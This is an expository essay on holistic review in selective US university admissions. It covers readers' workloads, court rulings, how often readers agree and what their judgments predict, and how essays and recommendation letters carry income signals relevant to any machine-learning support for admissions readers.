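# Holistic review in university admissions and the limits of machine learning as a support for human readers

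## What holistic review is and how an application is read

In holistic review, a college judges each applicant on the whole file (grades, courses, test scores, activities, essays, letters of recommendation and home circumstances) with no fixed formula for weighing the parts. It is mainly a practice of selective universities in the United States. Klasik (2025) reports in *College Admissions*, a survey of the research, that nearly all selective colleges use some version of it, though they weigh the parts differently. Such colleges are a small part of American higher education. In 2019 ratings, the three most competitive categories contained 21% of colleges and 11% of enrolments. Most colleges accept most applicants.

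Holistic review depends on readers, the permanent or seasonal staff who read and rate large numbers of applications. The Common App is an online form that students use to apply to roughly 1,150 colleges. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, counted 10,786,782 first-year applications through it that season from 1,527,328 applicants, an average of 7.06 each. Since 2016–17 the number of applicants has grown by 70% and the number of applications by 154%, partly because more colleges have joined. Growth in the latest year was slowest, at 3%, among colleges that admit fewer than a quarter of applicants, but some of those colleges already received very many applications. The University of California, Berkeley had more than 150,000 first-year and transfer applicants for fall 2026 and admitted 10.5% of the first-years, according to Open Campus' *UC Berkeley reclaims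 status as most selective campus in the UC system* (2026). Across all its campuses, the university admitted 78% of the Californians who applied as first-years, according to the University of California's *UC admits record number of California students* (2026).

Researchers have built and tested software that scores essays, predicts decisions or ranks files, and it could take over some of this reading. The central question is whether such software can support or replace human readers without making the admitted class less diverse by income or race. For race, many studies use the Common App's category of underrepresented minority (URM), which groups Black, Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander applicants. Hughes and colleagues found that URM applicants made up 36.9% of domestic applicants in 2025–26.

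### One file, from submission to decision

An application to a selective college contains a transcript, a profile of the high school, a list of up to ten activities, one or more essays, letters from teachers and a counsellor, and sometimes a test score. In 2025–26, more applicants reported a score than did not, but Hughes and colleagues found that first-generation applicants and those from poorer postcodes were less likely to report one.

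*Seasonal Reader* (2026), a University of Colorado Boulder advertisement for temporary staff, describes what readers judge from each part of an application. They judge academic preparation from the transcript, the quality of the courses, the test scores and the school's profile. They use letters to assess work habits and character, and essays to learn about special circumstances and life experience. For activities, they estimate the time and talent each one took. Much of this depends on context, meaning the school, family and neighbourhood circumstances in which the applicant built the record. For example, an applicant with four advanced courses has taken most of those available at a school that offers five, but only a few at a school that offers thirty.

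The first reader is often the officer who covers the applicant's region and knows its schools. Large offices also hire seasonal readers. *Admissions Application Review Specialist*, the University of Texas at Austin's advertisement for 2026–27, requires a bachelor's degree and excludes parents of high-school juniors and seniors. The university trains its recruits online for several weeks, and its trainers must certify them before they start. Texas readers finish each file by giving it one holistic score. *Adjunct Reader* (2026), a similar advertisement from Columbia College, describes a larger role. Its seasonal readers review 400 to 500 files at $45 an hour, write a summary and recommendation for each, and sit in committee to present them.

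The reading itself is harder to see from outside. In *Reading an Application*, an episode of Dartmouth's admissions podcast, the dean, Lee Coffin, distinguishes a "documentary" read, which summarizes the file page by page, from an "editorial" read, which assesses it against that year's pool. One of his younger colleagues types out the adjectives in the recommendation letters, and if every letter has the word "curious", he takes that as evidence. Another looks for a theme that runs through the essays, letters and activities but that the applicant never names. They also train themselves not to assume anything that isn't in the file, which can hurt an applicant who never learned what to include. When a file is thin, one of them considers what students at the applicant's school normally know about applying to a place like Dartmouth.

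Readers then rate the application. The fullest public account of these ratings is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Students for Fair Admissions, Inc. v. President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2023), which describes how admissions worked at Harvard and the University of North Carolina (UNC) before the decision forced changes. Harvard's first reader gave six scores from 1 (best) to 6: academic, extracurricular, athletic, school support, personal and overall. An overall 1 meant a better than 90% chance of admission. The personal score covered traits such as maturity, kindness and courage. Yale students who ask to see their files find a comparable record, a "workcard" with reviewers' comments and scores for essays, recommendations, tests and grades, according to Yale Daily News' *Students, administrators weigh merits of viewing admissions files* (2024).

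A second reader usually reviews the file after the first. *Admissions office changes method of reviewing applications* (The Swarthmore Phoenix, 2016) reports an admissions counsellor's account of the older routine at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania. The regional officer rated the file and wrote a summary, a second officer, usually picked at random, did the same, and the two ratings determined whether the full committee saw the file. After applications rose 41% in a year, Swarthmore replaced this routine with a University of Pennsylvania method in which two people read a file side by side and discuss it. Staff liked the speed and the chance to catch each other's blind spots. Some worried that the faster method would disadvantage the low-income and first-generation applicants the college was trying to recruit, and the office did not yet have evidence on whether it would.

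The committee's role varies between universities. At Harvard, regional subcommittees met for three to five days each and sent recommendations to a committee of 40, which discussed applicants one at a time and admitted by majority vote. At UNC, the first reader's decision usually stood, subject to review by a group of experienced staff. The group went over every decision using a short report that showed class rank, grades, test scores, the reader's ratings and whether the applicant was a state resident, a special recruit or the child of an alumnus.

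In the last step, the admissions committee considers the class as a whole. Harvard's committee would tentatively admit too many applicants and then cut some, a stage it called the "lop". The list of candidates for cutting showed each applicant's alumni parentage, recruited-athlete status, eligibility for financial aid, and race, none of which measured how good the applicant was. Colleges also have to consider enrolment targets and tuition revenue, so a strong applicant can lose a place at this stage for reasons unrelated to the merits of the application.

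### Minutes per file

UNC's roughly 40 readers each got through about five applications an hour, or one every twelve minutes. The University of Texas at Austin sets five an hour as a minimum and expects 75 to 120 a week from people working 15 to 19 hours. A reader who completes 120 in 19 hours spends under ten minutes on each. Cornell University's College of Human Ecology allowed more time in the 2025–26 season, asking seasonal readers for 2.5 to 3 applications an hour, or 20 to 24 minutes each. Cornell's agriculture college asked for about 30 per 19-hour week (38 minutes each) in early decision, the autumn round in which applicants commit to attend if admitted, and about 45 (25 minutes each) in the regular round. Penn's *Olympic Medals and College Admission* cites a newspaper report that in the paired method, two readers split an application and spend about eight minutes each on their halves.

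Reading time varies widely around the average. On the admissions blog, an officer at the University of Virginia described the pool as a line with clear offers at one end and clear denials at the other (UVA, 2015). Files at both ends are read quickly, and most of the time goes to those in between. Yale's admissions officers have since described on their podcast a new "initial review" that leaves them more time for the files that will get a full committee hearing. So triage was part of holistic review before machines were involved. Whether these quick readings are consistent or predict how students do later is a separate question.

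### What officers mean by the word

Admissions officers who all say they review holistically may be doing different things. For *What are We Talking About When We Talk About Holistic Review*, Bastedo, Bowman and colleagues (2018) surveyed 311 admissions officers at 174 colleges, all in the top three tiers of Barron's selectivity ratings. They were 31% of the 1,017 people invited from the profession's 2014 annual conference. Nearly 95% said that they used holistic admissions. The researchers sorted answers to the open question "What does holistic admissions mean to you?" into three definitions. A whole-file officer reads every part of the application and lets no single part decide. A whole-person officer also tries to see the applicant as an individual, including their character and what they could add to the campus. A whole-context officer does all this and judges the applicant's record in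 light of the opportunities they had.

| Definition | Most selective colleges (tier 1) | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 33% | 50% | 56% | 50% |
| Whole person | 20% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Whole context | 47% | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Colleges tend to advertise the whole-context definition, but fewer than a third of officers held it. Even within one office, at a large public university, half of eight officers gave the whole-file definition and half gave the whole-context one.

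The same officers had also taken part in an experiment. Each read three invented files, all from male applicants with the same race and intended major, and recommended denying, waitlisting or accepting each. The first applicant had excellent credentials from an upper-middle-class high school. The second went to the same kind of school but had weaker grades, courses and scores. The third had good grades and had taken the hardest courses at a poorer school, but those courses were less advanced than the first applicant's and his test scores were lower. Officers were randomly assigned to see different amounts of information about the schools. In one group, 154 officers saw basic facts such as size and graduation rate, along with the parents' education. The other 157 also saw average test scores, the share of pupils on free or reduced-price lunch, how many advanced courses the school offered,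 and where the applicant stood among classmates.

The randomly assigned school information gives the cleanest result. Across the whole sample, detailed information improved the low-income applicant's recommendation (a coefficient of 0.313 on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.122) but made no significant difference to the other two applicants. An officer's whole-context view had no significant effect of its own on the low-income applicant's chances (0.134, standard error 0.129). At the most selective colleges, however, detailed information helped him significantly more when the officer held that view (an interaction of 0.693, standard error 0.291). The combination had no measurable effect in the other two tiers.

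However, the same combination at the same colleges helped the middling applicant from the wealthy school even more (0.937). Bastedo and colleagues could only speculate that the extra detail might have made the strength of his school more visible. When a further analysis compared the applicants with each other, the whole-context view favoured the low-income applicant over the two richer ones, with an odds ratio of 1.78. Some of that gap arose because whole-context officers were harder on the star applicant, significantly so at the most selective colleges, rather than kinder to the low-income one.

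It is fair to say that officers who think about context admit more low-income students, but with caveats. The officers were not randomly assigned their definitions of holistic review, they gave those definitions after reading the invented files, and no real seat was at stake. The finding about information is better supported, though Klasik reports that in real admissions, officers who get more data on schools and neighbourhoods admit more under-resourced students, but who enrols stays largely the same.

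### Where the practice came from and what the courts allow

Holistic review began in the decades before the Second World War, when Harvard, Yale and Princeton grew uneasy about the number of Jewish students getting in on academic merit. As Bastedo and colleagues recount, the universities added character, personality and leadership to their criteria, which gave them discretion to favour affluent white Protestants. The courts did more to shape the later version. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a medical school's quota that held 16 of 100 places for minority applicants. Justice Powell's opinion, which became the guide for colleges, let them count race as a "plus" in an individual's file so long as they weighed it flexibly alongside everything else.

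In 2003 the Supreme Court ruled on two cases against the University of Michigan. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* it rejected the undergraduate college's system, which scored applicants out of 150 and gave every underrepresented minority applicant 20 points. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* it upheld the law school's system, in which readers considered race without assigning it a set number of points. Admissions offices could therefore consider race when reading applications individually, but not through a formula. The Court also said that it expected racial preferences to be unnecessary in 25 years.

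In June 2023 the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Harvard and UNC programmes violated the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that their goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. He also found that, because places are limited, favouring some applicants disadvantaged others, and that the programmes relied on stereotypes and had no end date. The ruling had no effect at many colleges, since about three in five American universities did not consider race and several states, including California, had already banned the practice.

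Applicants may still write about race, and the Court said that nothing in its opinion stops a university from considering an applicant's account of how race affected his or her life, "be it through discrimination, inspiration ...". A student who overcame discrimination can get credit for courage and determination, and one whose heritage led to a leadership role can get credit for what that student would bring to the campus. The university may not give credit for race itself or use essays to rebuild the old system. A human reader or a model that processes the essay therefore has to separate the applicant's race from the qualities or potential contributions that earn credit, though the applicant may have described both in a single sentence.

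### Admission by formula

Most of the world's large admission systems rely much less on human readers. Chinese universities fill each province's quota mainly in order of total score on the *gaokao*, the national entrance examination. Ireland converts school-leaving examination results into points, up to 625 with a bonus for higher-level mathematics, and for most courses a central office offers places from the top score down. A random number breaks ties for the last place. India's Institutes of Technology also rank applicants on an entrance examination, but fill reserved shares of their seats from separate lists for disadvantaged castes and tribes and for poorer families. The reserved seats build diversity into a formula, by a method that American courts have forbidden since *Bakke*.

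A formula has the advantage that anyone can check it. But in Klasik's survey, fixed formulas, lotteries and percent plans (which guarantee places to the top slice of every high school) all produce less racially diverse classes than holistic review does. Klasik also reports that selecting on academic factors alone produces students who earn less in the long run. Part of holistic review's advantage in racial diversity presumably came from weighing race directly, which colleges can no longer do.

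### The machine-learning terms

Holistic readers use their own judgment, rather than a formula with preset weights, to decide how much each part of an application counts. The usual machine-learning approach tries to infer those weights from past decisions. In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples, called training data. Here, the training data are several years of old applications and their outcomes. The features are the inputs the program may use, such as grade average, number of advanced courses, or the words of the essay. The label is the outcome the program learns to reproduce, such as "admitted" or a reader's score. An admission-prediction model is trained on past files and decisions, and it estimates a new applicant's probability of admission.

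The choice of label needs scrutiny because a model trained to predict "admitted" learns to reproduce the office's past decisions, including its mistakes and its habits of favouring certain schools. It does not learn who would have done well, because nobody observed how the rejected applicants would have fared. Researchers test the model on files it never saw in training, ideally from a later year, since a model can score well on its training files by memorising them.

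Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is a poor measure for this task. A program that rejected every first-year applicant to Berkeley in 2026 would have been right 89.5% of the time. Researchers mostly report the AUC ("area under the curve") instead, which is the chance that the model ranks a random admitted applicant above a random rejected one. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, two admitted and three rejected applicants form six pairs of one admitted and one rejected applicant. If the model ranks the admitted applicant higher in five of the six pairs, its AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

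AUC measures only how well a model orders applicants. Calibration measures whether its probabilities are right: of the applicants to whom a well-calibrated model gives 20%, about 20% get in. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving every probability from a well-calibrated model leaves the order and the AUC unchanged, but the forecasts are then half what they should be. A model that gave each Berkeley applicant 10.5% would match the overall rate exactly, but its AUC would be 0.5, so it couldn't help decide whom to read first. An office that only wants to sort its reading pile can tolerate poor calibration, but it becomes a problem if the office stops reading files below a cut-off of, say, 2%, because an applicant the model puts below 2% might really have a one in ten chance.

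## How consistent and how predictive human readers are

Any software that takes over some of the reading has to do it as well as the people who do it now. What matters most about those readers is their consistency, meaning how often they reach the same verdict on the same file, and how well their verdicts predict what admitted students go on to do. Researchers have studied both for decades, but seldom inside the admissions office of a selective college, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks such as scoring essays, interviewing for scholarships and choosing graduate students.

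### How often two readers agree

*A Study of the Inter-rater Reliability of University Application Readers*, a Bowling Green State University dissertation, examined about 15,000 reviews of undergraduate applications over three years at one institution and found that readers agreed in 97% of them. In the 208 reviews where readers disagreed, the topics of their comments included writing style, missing information and extracurricular activities. Women and international applicants were overrepresented in that group compared with the whole pool.

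High agreement can mean little, though, when most files get the same verdict. Two readers who each deny a random 90% of applicants will still agree on about 82% of files, because both deny 81% and both admit 1%. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa, which divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If readers deny 90% of applicants, 97% agreement gives a kappa of (0.97 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.83, which is excellent. If they deny 98%, chance alone yields 96.1% agreement, and the same 97% gives a kappa of only 0.23. Letting the second reader see the first one's comments can also inflate agreement.

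Ratings on a scale need other statistics, such as weighted kappa, which penalizes a gap of three points more than a gap of one. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applicants rather than from differences between readers or noise. *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended Statistics Tasks* (2024) follows a common rule of thumb for kappa, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is near perfect.

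*Using personal statements in college admissions* (2022) is the closest test of how readers judge essays. All 806 applicants to a psychology programme at a Dutch university had written about 250 words on their motivation. Two raters who knew nothing else about the applicants scored each one's suitability from 1 to 5. The ICC for a single rater was 0.32, so about two-thirds of the variation in one rater's scores was not shared with the other rater. When two raters instead used five scales with descriptions of the points on each, the ICC rose to 0.50.

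Averaging several readers' scores improves reliability. If one reader's scores have reliability r, the mean of k readers' scores has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). For two raters at 0.32, the formula gives 0.48, and the measured figure was 0.49. Offices usually have two readers per essay, but they would need nine to reach 0.80, or four if they used the structured scales.

Agreement on other kinds of reading ranges from equally poor to very good. *Inter-rater reliability and convergent validity of F1000Prime peer review* (2014) cites a pooled ICC of 0.34 and a kappa of 0.17 across 48 studies of journal referees. People agree more when they score only the writing. In *ICLE++* (2026), two annotators reached 0.755 on the overall quality of essays by learners of English. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored Korean essays by students and by large language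 models (LLMs), which are general-purpose text programs. On organization, one reader's ICC was 0.62 and the mean of three reached 0.83, though the mix of student and machine essays probably raised both figures. On creativity, agreement stayed low even for the mean of three. The highest figure is 0.88, for the agreement of one of the statistics graders with himself when he rescored answers he had marked seven years earlier. That may be near the best people can manage with a clear rubric.

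The reliability of readers' scores limits what any test of software against those scores can show. If one reader's scores have a reliability of 0.32, even a program that gave every applicant the true score would correlate with that reader at only 0.57, the square root of 0.32. Agreeing with one reader about as well as a second reader does is therefore a low standard for a model on personal statements and a much higher one on writing scored to a rubric.

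### Order, weather and workload

Some inconsistency comes from circumstances unrelated to the applicant, such as the order in which applicants are assessed. The best evidence on order is from interviews. Radbruch and Schiprowski (2024), in *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, analysed 29,466 interviews for a competitive German scholarship. Each evaluator sees twelve candidates over a weekend, and the schedule assigns candidates to evaluators and time slots more or less at random. After giving one candidate a yes (a rating of 8 or more out of 10), evaluators were about 15% less likely to give the next candidate a yes. In about 8,000 hiring interviews at a consulting firm, the drop was about 40%. No quota forced the evaluators to alternate.

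Radbruch and Schiprowski used ratings from other evaluators as an independent measure of each candidate's quality. The previous candidate's quality affected a rating about three times as much as that of the average other candidate in the sequence, and the effect was larger when the two were alike in gender or field of study. The researchers think evaluators judge each person against whoever comes most readily to mind. One extra yes for the preceding candidate, in one of a candidate's two interviews, cut the chance of final selection by about 20%. The scholarship programme told its evaluators about the problem, but this made no difference. Radbruch and Schiprowski also cite an earlier study of about 9,000 MBA interviews, in which a candidate's chances fell as the interviewer approved more of the others seen that day. The effect may be smaller for admissions readers because, unlike interviewers,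 they can reopen an earlier file.

In *Clouds Make Nerds Look Good*, Simonsohn examined 682 real university admission decisions and found that academic strengths counted for more on cloudy days and non-academic strengths for more on sunny ones. Simonsohn estimated that changes in cloud cover could raise a candidate's predicted chance of admission by up to 11.9% on average. The sample is small, so I would want to see the finding replicated.

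The evidence on fatigue is less clear. Bastedo, Bell and colleagues (2022), in *Admitting Students in Context*, note that many readers get through more than 100 applications a week on top of other duties. They argue that this load strengthens ordinary biases, but did not test it. In the German interviews, the carry-over from one candidate to the next was weaker after longer breaks, but it also weakened as evaluators saw more candidates, which is the opposite of what tiredness alone would predict.

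### Judgment against formula

A fixed formula gives the same file the same score regardless of the weather or which applicants came before. Psychologists have long asked whether formulas also predict better than people do. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, distinguish two ways of turning the same facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, people consider the facts, sometimes with colleagues, and reach a conclusion. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines the facts. Holistic review is clinical in this sense. A mechanical method can still use human ratings as inputs, as long as a rule combines them.

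The best-known comparison of a formula with human readers in admissions is Robyn Dawes's *A Case Study of Graduate Admissions* (1971), which examined doctoral applicants in psychology at the University of Oregon. A weighted combination of test scores, undergraduate record and college quality had a correlation of 0.40 with students' later achievement, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The admissions committee's average rating had a correlation of 0.19, but that figure is based on only 23 students, according to a table in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013).

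Kuncel and colleagues pooled 25 samples, from workplaces and universities, in which people's predictions of an outcome could be compared with a formula's. The people had the same information as the formula, and sometimes more.

| Outcome | Formula | Human judgment | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade average | 0.58 | 0.48 | 6 |
| Other academic outcomes (faculty evaluations, examinations, finishing the degree) | 0.47 | 0.46 | 3 |
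| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 | 9 |

If scores and grades both follow a bell curve, the formula would correctly pick which of two random students earns better grades about 70% of the time, and human judges about 66%. This modest advantage narrows slightly after adjusting for formulas doing worse on new groups of students. The formula's correlation with grades is then 0.56, against 0.48 for the judges.

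The near tie on other academic outcomes comes from studies that disagree sharply. Dawes's committee did much worse than the formula, but in a 1964 study of 38 graduate students, faculty ratings did much better than the formula (0.74 against 0.54). The academic samples all date from between 1943 and 1972, and only Dawes's judges were plainly an admissions committee. Judges in other studies included counsellors and psychology graduates. Still, the overall direction fits the wider literature. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found formulas about 10% more accurate than human judges on average in health and behaviour, and clearly better in a third to a half of studies. Meijer, Neumann and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion about choosing students and employees, and add that practitioners seldom use formulas.

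People often predict worse than equations despite having more information, and Kuncel and colleagues mostly blame inconsistency. A judge counts past achievements heavily for one candidate and lightly for the next. When researchers fit an equation to a judge's own past judgments, the equation usually predicts outcomes better than the judge does, which suggests that little of this variation is insight. Judges also add almost nothing to the predictions of the best equation. Because an equation weighs every candidate the same way, a model trained on an admissions office's past decisions could be more consistent than the office itself.

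Defenders of holistic review reply that grades were never the main goal. Colleges want to train leaders, fill an orchestra and enrol students from different backgrounds, and a formula can predict only outcomes that someone has measured. They are right that predicting grades is only part of what readers should be judged on, but that doesn't show that readers are good at the rest. If readers see something the formula misses, two of them working independently should depart from the formula in the same direction for the same applicant. In the Dutch study, readers' ratings correlated just 0.09 with first-year grades and about zero with dropping out, which a sense of the applicant's "fit" should have helped to predict. Structured scales improved agreement between readers but didn't change either correlation. Giving the statement more than 10% of the weight alongside an admission test made predictions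 worse. The study covered one unselective programme and very short statements, so a long file at a selective college may be more informative.

### What ratings of character pick up

The most contested subjective rating has been Harvard's personal rating, a score for traits such as maturity and kindness. It was central to the 2018 trial in Boston, where Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) accused Harvard of discriminating against Asian American applicants. On average, these applicants had better academic and extracurricular ratings than white applicants but lower personal ratings.

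SFFA argued that the gap reflected racial stereotypes. It pointed out that alumni interviewers, who had met the applicants, gave Asian Americans personal ratings similar to those of white applicants, while the admissions office's readers, who usually hadn't, gave Asian Americans lower ones. Harvard answered that its readers drew on essays and letters from teachers and counsellors, which a statistical analysis can't fully capture. It added that groups of applicants might differ in those materials for reasons outside the college's control.

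Much of the statistical dispute was over whether the personal rating belonged in a model of admission decisions. David Card, Harvard's economist, included it and found no significant penalty for being Asian American. Peter Arcidiacono, SFFA's economist, left it out because he thought race had already influenced it, and he found a penalty. Including a biased rating hides the bias, but excluding a fair one can make real differences look like bias.

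Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019, finding no intentional discrimination. She thought differences in letters and other materials probably explained most of the gap, but she could not rule out some unconscious bias. An appeals court upheld her ruling in 2020. The Supreme Court then decided the case on other grounds, which left the cause of the gap unresolved. A model trained on such ratings would reproduce the gap whatever its cause.

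*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked admission records from several selective colleges to tax records and test scores. Children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of twelve elite private colleges as middle-class children with comparable test scores. Higher admission rates explained two-thirds of that gap. Part of that admission advantage came from preferences for alumni children and recruited athletes, and roughly 30% came from stronger non-academic ratings, which went disproportionately to applicants from affluent private schools.

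They also found that test scores and academic ratings strongly predicted outcomes such as very high earnings, places at elite graduate schools and jobs at prestigious firms. Non-academic ratings did not predict these outcomes once they adjusted for which college a student attended. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that readers' impressions of character identify future leaders. However, tax records and prestigious employers are a narrow measure of leadership, and a college may reasonably value a future headteacher. The result also seems to conflict with Klasik's report that students chosen on academic factors alone earn less in the long run, perhaps because the studies covered different colleges and measured earnings differently.

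### Whether better information makes better readers

Readers may also misjudge applicants because they know too little about their backgrounds. People tend to credit a record to talent or effort and overlook circumstances, which psychologists call correspondence bias. The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT, built a dashboard to counter this bias. It rated the applicant's school and neighbourhood from 1 (least disadvantaged) to 100, using data on income, crime, housing and similar factors, and showed the applicant's SAT score beside those of others at the same school. There was reason to expect this to work, because in the earlier experiment with invented files, officers with fuller school information were 26–28% more likely to admit the low-income applicant.

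Bastedo and colleagues tested the dashboard by having admissions officers at eight universities reread about 18,000 real applications from past years, nearly all borderline cases. Each officer received some files with the dashboard and some without it, at random, and no officer received a file they had read the first time.

Across all the universities, taking part in the experiment made officers more favourable to disadvantaged applicants, but the dashboard did not. In the original decisions, each extra point of disadvantage multiplied an applicant's odds of admission by 1.006, after allowing for test scores and other characteristics. In the experiment, the figure was 1.011 for files without the dashboard and 1.009 for files with it. Bastedo and colleagues think that the short orientation beforehand prompted officers to look for information about applicants' circumstances already in the essays,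 letters and school profiles. The low stakes may also have contributed, since nobody had to find financial aid for the students they recommended.

The dashboard made a difference in narrower cases. For applicants from schools that sent a university few applications, each extra 100 SAT points relative to schoolmates raised the chance of a recommendation by about two percentage points with the dashboard. The dashboard had no such effect at familiar schools. At the universities with more holistic review, officers gave more weight to disadvantage when they had the dashboard. That result was significant only at the 10% level, and because the study compared several subgroups, it could be due to chance. Three of the seven researchers worked for the College Board. The safest reading is that context data helps a little where readers lack local knowledge, and that reminding them to consider context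 may matter at least as much.

The tool did not last, although more than 180 colleges, universities and scholarship organizations were using it for real decisions by 2020–21. In 2019 critics attacked its "adversity" score, and some of them wrongly believed that it changed students' SAT results. The College Board dropped the word "adversity" and renamed the tool Landscape. Higher Education Today's *New College Board Service Provides Additional Admissions, Student Advising Resources* (2019) reported plans for wider use after a three-year pilot.

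The College Board announced in September 2025 that it was ending Landscape, although the tool contained no information about race. Insight Into Academia's *College Board Ends Admissions Tool Amid Federal Pressure* reports that its statement cited changing policy on "how institutions use demographic and geographic information in admissions". Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *College Board Ends Tool That Helped Colleges Find Disadvantaged Students* links the decision to pressure from the Trump administration, and Blavity's *College Board Cancels Landscape Tool* adds that SFFA was reviewing the tool. Julie Park, a professor at the University of Maryland, objected that ending it would undermine efforts to recruit low-income students, according to the university's *Op-Ed*. Colleges that relied on Landscape now have to gather the figures themselves or read applications without them, and a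 college that feeds neighbourhood data into its own software could face the same legal scrutiny.

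## Which parts of an application resist measurement

Software can use an application only after someone has turned it into data. A test score is already a number. A program can count the words in a physics teacher's letter or estimate its tone, but the result may not mean the same thing for every applicant.

One obstacle is that no record exists of an essay's true quality. The usual label is a reader's score, and readers often disagree. *Qualitative information in undergraduate admissions* (Rothstein, 2022) describes about 10,000 files at the University of California, Berkeley, that different readers marked "No", "Possible" or "Yes" without seeing any recommendation letters. The readers gave the same verdict 65% of the time. Chance alone would produce about 43% agreement, given how often each set of readers used each verdict, so kappa is about 0.39. Agreement would probably have been lower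 if the later readers had not been able to see the earlier scores.

An applicant's circumstances also change what a fact about them means. Partly for this reason, Kim, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Inequity and College Applications*, decided against using software to rate the tone of school counsellors' letters. A program would probably mark a sentence about a family's money troubles as negative, while an admissions officer might count it in the applicant's favour. A college can record some circumstances as data, as the College Board's dashboard did, but only those that somebody thought of in advance.

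Applicants also adapt to whatever a college scores. According to Campbell's law, the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will distort it. In *Essay content and style are strongly related to household income and SAT scores*, Alvero, Giebel and colleagues (2021) expect automated review to lead applicants, especially the savviest, to look for new ways to present themselves favourably. Applicants do this for human readers too, but readers differ from one another, whereas anyone who works out a fixed rule can exploit it every time.

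### Essays

Essays have all of these problems, and they also reveal a good deal about who wrote them. In *AI and Holistic Review*, Alvero, Arthurs and colleagues (2020) studied 283,676 essays by 93,136 applicants to a selective state university system. All the applicants identified as Latinx, so differences in language between racial groups could not explain the results. A program used only the words of each essay to predict the writer's gender and whether the family's reported income was above the group's median of about $43,000. The researchers trained the program on four fifths of the essays and tested it on the remaining fifth, rotating until they had tested it on every fifth.

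Logistic regression, a simple method that gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, predicted gender correctly 77% of the time, where always guessing "female" would be right 58% of the time. It predicted income correctly 66% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. A neural network, which can capture much more complicated patterns, did barely better. (The paper's introduction gives 74% as the best income result, but the highest figure in its results table is 69%.) Applicants below the median income used "undocumented" 6.5 times as often as those above it, and "rent" 5.6 times as often. Richer applicants wrote more about scouting, rowing and Switzerland. Most of these words reflect the life experience that the essay is meant to draw out, and none of them measures merit.

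The 2021 study compared essays with the SAT, which critics have long called a wealth test. The researchers randomly sampled 59,723 University of California applicants, each of whom had written four essays of up to 350 words. They measured content with a topic model, which grouped words that tend to occur together into 70 topics. They measured style with a standard dictionary program that counts features such as commas, verbs and long words. They then tested how well each set of features predicted family income and SAT scores for applicants outside the training data.

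| Information used | Share of variation in income explained | Share of variation in SAT scores explained |
|---|---|---|
| SAT score | 12% | n/a |
| Essay topics | 16% | 49% |
| Essay style | 13% | 44% |
| Topics and style together | 17% | 53% |

Essay topics predicted family income better than the SAT did, but neither predicted it well. Topics explained 16% of the variation in income, equivalent to a correlation of 0.4, which is far too weak to estimate an individual family's income. Essays were much more strongly related to SAT scores. Applicants who wrote more on a topic labeled "seeking answers" tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.57), and those who wrote more about time management tended to have lower ones (−0.40). Comma use had a correlation of 0.43 with SAT scores. The relationship between essays and scores was weaker but persisted among applicants in the same tenth of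 the income distribution, with topics explaining 40% of the variation in scores for middle-income applicants and 25–30% for the richest.

Alvero and colleagues do not think commas make an essay better. They did not look at readers' scores or admission decisions, so their study can't show that readers reward the richer applicants' style. They note that an ethnographer who watched admissions officers at work some 20 years earlier thought essays had a negligible role in final decisions. The consequence for software is more direct because essays are a proxy for income, meaning they carry information about it. A program that scores essays could therefore favour richer applicants even if the college hid their income from it. Both sets of essays were written before applicants could ask a chatbot to write one.

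### Letters of recommendation

A recommendation letter depends on the writer's circumstances as well as the applicant's. Kim and colleagues analysed 615,557 counsellor letters submitted through the Common App in 2018–19 and 2019–20. They report that the national average load is 385 students per counsellor, while the recommended load is 250. Private-school counsellors spend about 65% more time on college advising than public-school counsellors. Earlier research that Kim and colleagues review found that counsellors often reuse text between letters, especially in large public schools. In EdSurge's *Are High School Counselors Encouraging AI for College Applications?* (2025), a West Virginia counsellor estimates that he writes 120 to 150 letters a year and says he turns to AI when short of time or stuck.

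Letters for Black, Hispanic, first-generation and low-income students are often shorter and give less detail about intellectual promise and activities than letters for private-school students, according to the University of Maryland College of Education's *Black, Hispanic, First-Gen Students Receive Shorter Letters of Recommendation*. But Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Letters of Recommendation by High School Counselors in Selective College Admissions*, stress that the consequences depend on how a college uses letters. A college that compares letters across the whole pool will find different gaps from one that compares letters from the same school or counsellor. Software that ranks letters has to use one comparison or the other, and the same letter could rank high in one and low in the other.

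Inflated praise makes recommendation letters harder to measure. Kim's earlier study of teachers' letters found that negative sentences were exceptionally rare, so a program that measures positive tone has little variation to measure. Letters also reflect their writers. Kim and colleagues cite a 1981 finding that letters by one person about two different applicants agreed more than letters by two people about the same applicant.

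Berkeley ran an unusually good test of what letters of recommendation add. It had not routinely asked for them, and some faculty feared that applicants from poorer schools would struggle to get strong ones. In 2016–17 it invited letters from applicants who looked marginal, mainly those the first reader had marked "Possible". The second reader saw the letters, and after the university had made its decisions, a third set of readers scored about 10,000 of the same files without them. The reader with the letters gave the higher score in 26% of cases and the lower one in 15%. The third readers may have been stricter, which would explain part of that difference.

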